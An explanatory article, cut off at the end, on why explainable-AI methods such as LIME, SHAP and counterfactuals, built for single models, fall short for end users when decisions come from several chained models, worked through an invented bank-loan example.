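# Explaining decisions made by several AI models together: what existing explanation methods leave out for end users

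## What is an explanation for an end user, and what is a multi-model system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that builds methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of these methods deal with a single machine-learning model, which is a program fitted to past data that turns inputs into one prediction. Many decisions about people come from several models working together, some of which belong to firms the person has never dealt with.

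In this invented and simplified example, a woman applies online to her bank for a loan. The bank sends her details to two other companies. A fraud firm uses her address, phone and similar details to produce a fraud score, and a credit firm uses her record of borrowing and repayment to produce a credit score. The bank's own model uses both scores, her income and the sum she wants to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. Finally, the bank applies rules that its staff wrote by hand. It refuses an application if the fraud score is above one limit or the estimated chance of default is above another, and otherwise approves it. The bank refuses her application. She is an end user of this system, meaning someone who did not build it but uses it or is subject to its decision.

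### The applicant's questions and the developer's

She will probably want to know why the bank refused, what she could change, whether she has grounds to contest the decision, and whom to ask. The first three questions match the aims that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets for explanations of automated decisions, which are to help the people affected understand, contest and change the result. Lay people also raise the question of whom to ask when researchers let them choose their own questions. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people with little or no experience of AI about one of two systems, an algorithm for predicting employment or a health wristband for older people. Participants asked who was responsible for the system, why it had been introduced, and what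 the options for correction were.

Participants asked 69 questions about the system's background and 89 about its use in practice. None of these question types was in the earlier list that Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) had drawn up with the help of 20 design practitioners in *Questioning the AI*. The largest group, 187 questions, was about the system's technical workings, but participants asked many of these only after the researchers had shown them that list. The participants were deciding whether a system should be adopted, not disputing a decision about themselves, so the counts are only a rough guide to what a refused applicant would ask.

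Developers want different things from explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Data scientists hoped explanations would help them understand why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data had drifted from the training data, and get a model through internal audit. Some also needed reasons to give to customers. In practice, though, engineers were the most common readers. When a lender used explanations on a loan-repayment model, a loan officer read them rather than the applicant.

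### Attributions and counterfactuals

The technique Bhatt and colleagues encountered most often was feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it affected the output.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gets such numbers by experiment. It makes many copies of the case being explained, each with some features switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the case, π sets what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. The method is clearly useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to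 a classifier that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

LIME is a local method because it explains one output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations from global ones, which describe how the model works in general. The two can differ for the same model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a credit model in which income has half the weight overall, but credit history determines the outcome of a particular application. LIME is also model-agnostic, which means it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model and is usually faster as a result.

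*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which has both model-specific and model-agnostic versions. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the case, and adds features one at a time until it reaches the actual output. What a feature adds can depend on which features came before it, so SHAP averages its contribution over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value, from game theory. For a plain weighted sum with independent features, the model-specific version multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For an arbitrary model, the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate the Shapley values.

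A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced the other outcome, rather than dividing a number among the inputs. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Finding such a change doesn't require looking inside the model. There are usually several, and the smallest is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others. Wachter and colleagues suggest that offering a varied set may help more.

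### One Shapley value in full

Suppose the fraud firm uses a simple model that gives an applicant a score of 1, which raises a flag, if her address and device are both new, and 0 otherwise. Both are new for this applicant, so she scores 1. The baseline, or reference case, is a customer with an old address and a known device, who scores 0.

Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in the set S take her values and the rest take the baseline's. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

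φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Here n is 2, so for the address there are only two such sets, the empty one and the one that holds the device, and each has weight ½. Adding the new address to the empty set changes nothing: 0 − 0. Adding it once the device is already new raises the flag: 1 − 0. The address therefore gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and by the same steps so does the device.

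If the model instead raises the flag when either feature is present, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

| Order of adding | Both needed: address adds | Both needed: device adds | Either enough: address adds | Either enough: device adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, then device | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Device, then address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

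The attributions are identical in both cases, but what the applicant can do about the flag differs. If the model needs both features to flag her, she can clear the flag by applying again from her old phone. If either feature is enough, switching phones would not clear it. A counterfactual distinguishes the two cases because it shows whether she needs to change one feature or both.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution of this additive kind that meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result holds for a given v, which someone has to choose. Choosing v includes choosing the baseline. If the applicant is compared with a customer who has also just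 moved but uses a known device, then under the both-needed rule the device gets the full 1 and the address gets 0.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the consequences for the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by the full 4. If the entry for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason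 to check it. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the line between approval and refusal, since the notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short.

Evidence suggests that lay people struggle to use these outputs. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine-learning training saw three explanations of a model's score for a credit-card limit increase. They had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt the score, what raising a feature would do, and what would bring the score up to 50. No single explanation had the answers to all four questions, and participants rarely noticed this. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important. Four wrongly took the sign of an attribution to show which way to change the feature. Seeing all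 three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these misreadings.

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 8,860 adults decided whether to accept or challenge five invented credit decisions made by one small decision tree. People who saw only what data was available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past ones were right 82% of the time. People who saw the features the algorithm used, their importance and the exact decision rule did 7 percentage points worse, and were more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision. The gap was widest when the algorithm refused an applicant after ignoring a relevant fact, an income of £280,000. In the first group, 51% challenged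 that refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the rule.

### Systems of several models

Three models and a set of rules produced the bank's refusal. A multi-model system consists of two or more models, possibly with rules and tools, that jointly produce one outcome. It is easiest to picture as a graph. Each node is a component, meaning a single model, rule set or tool. An arrow marks a component boundary, where one component's output becomes another's input. An output that crosses a boundary, such as the credit score, is an intermediate output.

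Hong and Fan (2024), in *Reconciling Explanations in Multi-Model Systems through Probabilistic Argumentation*, define such systems in nearly these terms, but only for prediction models. They distinguish external inputs, which a model receives from outside the system, from internal inputs, which it receives from another model. The applicant's repayment record is an external input to the credit firm's model, and the credit score is an internal input to the bank's. The fraud score has two arrows, one to the bank's model and one directly to the rules.

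Engineers more often use the term "compound AI systems", which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues made popular in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024). *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) requires a large language model among the components, which would exclude the bank, while *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) counts any system that tackles a task with several interacting components. One reason to build them is cost. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports three case studies in which combinations of components came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single models while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%.

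The simplest multi-model system is a chain, in which one model's output feeds the next, as the credit score feeds the bank's model. Whether the outcome can be attributed to earlier models in the chain is a harder question than it looks. Some chains can stop early, such as what Gravara and colleagues call a cascade, where a cheap model handles the case first and the system calls a stronger one only if the first answer scores too low. Two people with similar requests may therefore get answers from different models.

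In another common arrangement, rules are applied to the models' outputs. The bank's limits turn a graded score into a yes or a no, so a small difference in the score changes the outcome only if it moves the score across a limit.

Models can also work in parallel on the same case, and a vote or some other procedure then combines their outputs, which may conflict. Hong and Fan describe a system for diagnosing brain disease in which one model analyzes a scan, another analyzes a cognitive test, and two further models use those results. When the scan is abnormal, one of these two outputs a 0.6 probability of early Alzheimer's disease, while the other outputs only a 0.2 probability that the patient is at high risk of brain disease. A patient who saw both figures would reasonably wonder which to believe.

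Language-model agents with tools have the least fixed structure of these systems. An agent receives a goal, chooses a tool such as a database search or a calculator, reads the result and decides on the next step. In the other kinds of system, the designer usually sets the connections between components in advance. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) calls such systems static and represents them as directed graphs in which no path leads back to its starting point. An agent chooses its steps during the run and may loop several times, so anyone who wants the graph for a particular case has to reconstruct it afterwards from the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

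None of these drawings shows who owns which node. In the loan example, two arrows carrying the fraud score and one carrying the credit score cross from one company to another. This limits what the bank can see and makes it harder to determine what each firm owes the applicant.

### Faithfulness, and the two levels of explanation

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects what the model did. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the tool because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its output.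 Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since an explanation only approximates the model.

Faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the features an explanation names and checks whether the output falls, while another keeps only those features and checks whether the output survives. The explanation "because the device is new" can pass one test and fail the other. If the fraud model needs both the new device and a second feature to raise a flag, removing the new device clears the flag, so the explanation passes the first test. It fails the second because the new device alone raises no flag. If either feature is enough, the results are reversed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open and that they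 have to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

When a system has several components, an explanation can be faithful to one component or to the whole system. A model-level explanation explains why one component gave its output, while a system-level explanation explains why the whole system gave its outcome, including how the components combined. Hong and Fan note that highlighting the parts of a scan behind one model's prediction is useful, but that someone still has to work out how that prediction relates to the other models' predictions.

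Suppose the fraud flag put the applicant over the bank's fraud limit. If she asks the credit firm, it can tell her that heavy use of her cards lowered her credit score. That may be entirely faithful to the credit firm's model, but it is wrong as an explanation of the refusal. The bank would have refused her under its fraud rule whatever her credit score, so paying down her cards would not help. To explain the refusal, somebody would have to tell her that the bank refused her because of its fraud rule, that the score used in the rule came from the fraud firm, and that the combination of a new address and a new phone produced that score.

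## Why do most methods explain a single model, and can a whole system be treated as one?

Explanations that follow a decision through a whole system predate most current methods. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "XAI system" to programs meant to show users the reasoning that led from an order, through the program's knowledge and inferences, to its actions. The first known example was Full Spectrum Command, a military simulation from 2002. Most of the field developed later around deep learning, which produced single networks that nobody could interpret.

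### Methods and tools for one model

The methods that followed explain a function, y = f(x). For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues define f as a model that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. Lundberg and Lee likewise start from one prediction model. Bhatt and colleagues use the same notation to describe what companies do, writing that each organisation they interviewed "has deployed an ML model f". In this framing, an explanation has to relate x to y but does not have to cover where x came from. The credit score is one of the numbers in x for the bank's model, so an explanation that stops at "your credit score was low" is complete by the method's standard.

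*Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys of the field, and listed 39 open challenges. None is about explaining a decision that several models made together. The closest by name is "machine-to-machine explanation".

There is also a technical reason: the best-known shortcuts for computing Shapley values quickly depend on one model's internals. Models made of decision trees, which are common in finance, are an example. Each tree sends a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, an endpoint that holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. TreeSHAP, an algorithm from Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, goes through each tree once and tracks how much each branch contributes to all combinations of features together, instead of rerunning the model for every combination. According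 to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 leaves and a depth of 4, that comes to 256,000, whereas 50 features have about a quadrillion combinations.

The shortcut works only within a single component. TreeSHAP can give the credit score a Shapley value within the bank's model, but it can't trace the score back to the inputs behind it because it has no access to the credit firm's model. Methods for neural networks have the same limitation. Many of them use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, and a hand-written rule with a fixed cutoff has no useful gradient.

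Software and benchmarks also focus on single models. Labarta and colleagues describe the common toolkits, including SHAP's, as add-ons that developers attach to an existing model to produce diagnostic plots. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, using three types of model, but always explained one model at a time. Their comparison therefore could not have shown any advantage of a method for explaining combinations of models.

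Users of explanation methods tend to take what is available. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 people who had used such methods. When asked why they had chosen a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

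### Who reads explanations, and who tests them

When the same survey asked whom the explanations were for, 62% of respondents named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in the field of application, and 29% named non-experts. Respondents could give several answers. About 70% of them were academics, so the figures may not represent industry well, but they fit the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, in which engineers were the main readers of explanations. An engineer is usually best served by an explanation of a single model, because that is what she has to fix.

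Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations kept explanations from end users because the explanations often conflicted with domain experts' judgement, some took too long to compute on the spot, and some risked exposing private data. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) add that the field's most popular aim, opening the "black box", has become less attainable with large language models, especially for people who aren't AI experts.

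If end users rarely read explanations, we would expect researchers to rarely test explanations on them. In the best-known count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) had evaluated their explanations with people. Working with a librarian for three months, they searched the Scopus database for English-language papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, excluding reviews and workshop papers. They then narrowed the results to 253 papers with terms that suggested testing on people. Three readers scored each of these to identify the 128, setting 16 aside as off topic.

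The true share is almost certainly higher. The narrower search looked for "human" or "user" followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as untested. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 11% claimed a user study. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Suh and colleagues allow for a large error, but note that even ten times as many tested papers would make up only 7%.

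Tests on people are uncommon, though not as rare as the headline figure suggests, and many are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies didn't closely reflect real users and settings, and most had shortcomings such as having no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison.

This probably helped the single-model approach last. In the conference sample, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, but an explanation of the credit score could pass such a test without accounting for the refusal. Only someone in the applicant's position would notice the omission.

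### Models compute, systems act

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal computations that cause a neural network's output, have also argued that explaining a model may not explain the system people use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a language model, strictly speaking, only gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Other software then picks one, and may also run the model repeatedly, call tools or bring in further models. The model and this software together make up the system, and they write that "though models may think, only systems behave." An account of the model's internals explains the probabilities, but it explains the system's action only if the step from probabilities to action is simple and well understood.

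That step can change the decision. Suppose a language model reads a loan file and gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" a probability of 0.4. A system that always takes the more likely word approves the loan. A system that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities refuses it 40% of the time. If the system makes five such picks and goes with the majority, it refuses about 32% of the time. All three systems use the same model, so the model alone can't be the reason one refused an applicant whom another approved.

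Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is conceptual, and they don't test it on a real system. It is also weaker for simple systems. If the software simply picks the most likely word, explaining the model comes close to explaining the system. They expect trouble mainly where a system runs a model many times before answering, pools several models, or consists of several agents. The agents' joint behaviour may be as hard to derive from any one of them as a flock's is from a single bird. They call the focus on single models "historically contingent" and see an opening for a new field that explains whole systems. Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, want whole-system explanations for language models that use tools.

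### Wrapping the system as one function

There is a good reply to all of this. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it can treat twenty models as if they were one. In the loan example, let x be all the information that enters the system from outside, s the fraud model, c the credit model, d the bank's own model and r its rules. The whole system is then

F(x) = r( d( c(x), s(x), x ), s(x) ),

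where each component uses only the parts of x that it needs, and F(x) is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. F is a function like any other. LIME can approximate it, a counterfactual search can look for a small change that turns the 1 into a 0, and Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result applies to it as it does to a single model.

For the refused applicant, this gives a better answer than the credit firm could. The comparison is with an approved customer who has an old address, a known device and light card use. If the applicant's heavy card use lowers her credit score, but never by enough to take her over the bank's limit for default, then changing it never changes F, whatever her other inputs are. Her card use therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, and her new address and new device get 0.5 each. Unlike the credit firm's explanation, this one leaves her cards out. It also avoids much of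 Ayonrinde and Jaburi's objection, since it explains what the system did.

Wrapping the whole system as a single model works best when one organisation runs every component, each run is quick and cheap, and the same input always gives the same outcome. A lender that had built all three models itself could wrap them with existing software.

The bank in the example would find this much harder, because it would have to query both suppliers' models. The calculation above assumed that somebody could run the credit model on a version of the applicant with light card use. But the bank sends only her details, and the credit firm looks up her borrowing in its own records. Unless the firm agrees to score altered records, the bank can vary only the details it sends.

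Even with access, the number of runs is a problem. LIME's running time depends on how many altered copies it makes and how long the model takes on each. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one example. If the loan system took a second per run, explaining one refusal would take about 83 minutes and 5,000 enquiries to each supplier, who may well charge for them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues conclude that model-agnostic methods are often practical for a single explanation but can quickly become impractical for a whole dataset. A bank could probably do this for a disputed refusal, but not for every refusal.

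Many of the altered copies will also be odd. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the easier-to-estimate version of the Shapley value fills in missing features from other people's data, which can produce unrealistic combinations. A fraud model is meant to flag applications with inconsistent details, so it might flag some of these copies only because they are artificial.

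The results can also vary from one run to the next. The same review lists 15 model-agnostic ways of estimating Shapley values, all of which vary randomly to some degree in ordinary use, and nine model-specific ways, seven of which do not. The fraud rule that needs both a new address and a new device illustrates the problem, although nobody would need to sample with only two inputs. Each input should get exactly 0.5. If a program draws ten random orders of the inputs, its estimate for the address is the share of draws in which the address comes last. That share is exactly 0.5 in only about a quarter of runs. In the others, the program ranks one input above the other by chance, and a notice with room for one reason would give the higher-ranked input. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

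### When the wrapped answer is enough

An applicant who only wants to know what to change before applying again may need only an explanation that treats the whole system as one model, as long as every component worked properly. If applying from a known device would get her approved, she doesn't need to know which firm's model reacted to the new one.

She needs more if one of the suppliers made a mistake. Suppose another applicant is refused but would be approved if his new address were replaced with his old one. The fraud model may treat a recent move as a warning sign, or the credit firm may look up records by address and have given him the previous tenant's unpaid debts. If both versions of the system make the same decision on every altered application, a method that sees only applications and decisions has to give his new address as the explanation in both cases. If the fraud model reacted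 to the move, his records are correct and waiting a few months may help. If the credit firm mixed up the records, he has an error to dispute, but the explanation gives him no reason to look for it or contact the firm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a distinction for the layers of a neural network that also fits a system of several models. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the intermediate steps. An explanation that treats the whole system as one model can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

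The bank could tell the two cases apart by recording both scores on every run. If the credit firm mixed up the records, restoring the old address would change only the credit score. But then the bank would no longer be treating the system as one function, and would have to work out how the explanations of the parts fit together.

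## Why can the explanations of the parts not simply be added up?

In a simpler version of the loan system, every component does plain arithmetic. Let a be the number of credit cards the applicant holds and b the number of years since she last missed a payment. The fraud firm treats many cards as a warning sign and gives her a score of 0.5a. The credit firm treats them as a sign that other lenders trust her and gives her 0.5a + b. The bank subtracts the fraud score from the credit score and approves anyone with a result of 2 or more. Since (0.5a + b) − 0.5a = b, her cards have no effect on the decision.

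Suppose she has four cards and last missed a payment one year ago. The Shapley values below use a baseline customer for whom both numbers are zero.

| | Cards | Years since missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Credit score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The two explanations added up | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The bank's result | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both suppliers can truthfully tell her that her cards mattered most to their scores. If she acts on this and cancels two cards, both scores fall by 1 and the bank refuses her again. Another year without a missed payment would get her approved.

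Subtracting the suppliers' numbers, as the bank does with the scores, does give the right answer: 2 − 2 = 0 for the cards and 1 − 0 = 1 for the payments. Shapley values can be combined in the same way as the outputs whenever the system's output is a weighted sum of its components' outputs. A forest of decision trees outputs the average of its trees' outputs, so *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains the forest by averaging the trees' Shapley values. But whoever combines the numbers has to know the weights, and here only the bank knows them.

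Knowing the bank's rule is not always enough either. The two fraud rules compared earlier gave identical Shapley values, so nobody can tell from those values whether changing only her device would bring her under the bank's fraud limit. Some methods still use approximations to pass credit back through a chain of models.

### Explaining the combination

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, "Composition itself requires explanation." Their example is a model that computes one risk factor from a patient's age and another from blood pressure. Even a full explanation of both parts doesn't show whether the model adds the factors or multiplies them. Suppose the age factor is 2 and the blood-pressure factor is 3, and treatment would lower the blood-pressure factor to 1. Treatment would then lower the patient's risk score from 5 to 3 if the model adds the factors,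 but from 6 to 2 if it multiplies them.

Merry and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They draw a model as a graph whose nodes can compute any function, and explain it with annotations. Each annotation consists of a part of the graph, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. A leaf annotation explains one part in isolation. A composition annotation explains how the outputs of several parts combine at the junction where they meet. A complete explanation needs a leaf annotation for every node, a composition annotation for every combination, and one top-level annotation that runs from the model's inputs to its output.

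In the loan example, the suppliers' explanations could serve as leaf annotations. The missing composition annotation would be that the bank subtracts the fraud score from the credit score, so the number of cards cancels out. The bank's formula would be the evidence for this.

A composition annotation can also be true but useless. Merry and colleagues note that one could annotate a formula with 10,000 inputs by writing that all 10,000 effects add up, but this would help almost nobody. The formula becomes explainable only if the inputs fall into groups that mean something to the reader. Merry and colleagues found such groups in PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. Their explanation has 12 leaf annotations (one for each predictor), four composition annotations for groups such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole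 model.

This shows that the test can be met for a published formula of moderate size. The explanation is for academics who know predictive models, and its authors checked it themselves, so this doesn't show that patients would understand it. PREDICT is also a single model that anyone can inspect. In a system with several owners, the person writing the composition annotation may not be able to see the junction.

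### Units, baselines and meaning

Effects may add up on one scale but not on another. PREDICT adds its predictors' effects on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the ordinary hazard scale. An extra year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, which is a larger absolute increase for someone already at high risk. Suppliers' scores may also be on different scales. If one firm reports that an input lowered the applicant's score by 40 points and another firm reports that it raised her probability of fraud by 0.3, nobody can combine the two figures without knowing how the bank converts them.

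The explanations can also use different baselines. Suppose the credit firm still compares the applicant with a customer who has no cards, but the fraud firm compares her with one who has four. Her cards now get 2 in the credit explanation and 0 in the fraud explanation. Subtracting correctly gives 2 − 0 = 2, although the cards still have no effect on the decision. This happens because the combined explanation compares her with an impossible customer who has both no cards and four cards.

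Two suppliers could both report "SHAP values" and mean different quantities, because the name doesn't specify which baseline they used. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common versions. Baseline SHAP fills in missing features from one reference case. Interventional SHAP draws them from a population regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share those features.

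Even when units and baselines match, the intermediate output may mean nothing to the end user. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) recommends that explanations use quantities people easily understand. A credit score probably qualifies, but a list of several hundred numbers that an image model passes to the next model does not, and no one could act on being told that "the third number was too low". The paper also notes a trade-off, since simpler pieces are easier to understand but an explanation then needs more of them. Splitting an explanation at the component boundaries is convenient for engineers, but the resulting pieces may not suit the person reading it.

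### Components that depend on each other's faults

When an outcome is wrong, people often want to know which component caused the error. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using a system that captions images. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits the image best.

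For 1,000 images, Nushi and colleagues had crowd workers correct one component's output by hand, for example by removing objects that were not in the picture. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
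| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best component to improve. Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop was seven images in a thousand and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption got worse after the list was corrected, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

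Several components can also contribute to the same mistake. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues conclude that the three errors cannot be separated.

On average, the gains in this experiment nearly add up. Correcting the components one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. That could be close enough for a designer deciding what to improve, but an end user wants to know about one caption, and the average is little help with that. The method also needs intermediate outputs that people can read and correct, such as words and sentences, which many systems' components don't produce.

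In the bear example, a correction in one place causes an error in another. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem when a whole model is replaced with a more accurate one. In the loan example, suppose the credit firm finds that cards don't predict repayment and drops them, so that its score is now just b. An applicant with four cards who last missed a payment three years ago used to get 3 from the bank's formula and was approved. She now gets 3 − 2 = 1 and is refused. The credit firm can truthfully tell her that it ignores her cards, even though they are now the reason for her refusal.

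The bank could repair this by refitting its formula to the new scores, but Wu and colleagues show that refitting doesn't always help. An image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike. A second model that uses its output to identify breeds then has less information for telling them apart, even after retraining. The researchers also produced such failures in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The problem is harder to avoid when different firms own the models, since a firm that buys a model from a cloud provider usually can't change it.

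### How hard is the calculation?

If the parts' explanations can't be added up, the alternative is to explain the combination directly. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how much computation this takes for ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on one answer. They call an explanation tractable if the time to compute it exactly grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. No method can guarantee this for an intractable explanation, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture is true.

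With no limit on the number of models, all five kinds of explanation studied are intractable for voting ensembles, even when each model is very small. The results differ when the number of models is fixed.

| What the explanation gives | Linear models | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Whether certain inputs guarantee the outcome | Intractable with two | Tractable |
| The fewest inputs to change to reverse the outcome | Intractable with two | Tractable |
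| The fewest inputs that guarantee the outcome | Intractable with five | Intractable with one |
| How often the outcome stays the same if only certain inputs are fixed | Intractable with one | Tractable |
| Shapley values | Intractable with one | Tractable |

A linear model takes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a cutoff. To reverse the decision of one such model, one can simply change the inputs with the largest effect first, but when even two are combined, finding a change that reverses their joint decision can be hard. The proof relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly a given target. No known method always solves this problem quickly. Suppose one model outputs yes if the selected numbers add up to more than the target, the other outputs yes if they add up to less, and the ensemble outputs yes if either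 model does. The ensemble then outputs no only when the selected numbers add up to exactly the target, so finding a change that turns a yes into a no means solving subset-sum.

In two of the rows for linear models, a single model is already intractable, so those rows show less about the effect of combining models than they seem to. If the weights are small whole numbers, a single linear model becomes tractable, but an ensemble remains intractable. In this theory, one neural network is already as hard to explain as several. Trees are tractable only in a limited sense, because the time grows roughly as m^k for k trees with m leaves each. With 16 leaves per tree, m^k is 4,096 for three trees and about a trillion for ten.

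TreeSHAP can quickly explain an ensemble of a thousand trees, but this speed depends on what the ensemble outputs. Marzouk and colleagues show that baseline and interventional Shapley values are tractable for tree ensembles that output a number, and intractable for those that output a class by vote. A lender can therefore quickly explain the score that its trees add up to, but has no such guarantee for the yes-or-no decision that follows.

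Bassan and colleagues extend the intractability results to systems in which another model combines the outputs, provided that model could act as a majority vote. This covers many arrangements like the bank's. But these results concern exact answers in the worst case as systems grow. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, and a lender with fast models of its own could try them all.

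### Errors over several stages

Another theoretical limit applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results, often with citations. Some systems repeat this over several stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that errors can start at any stage and compound.

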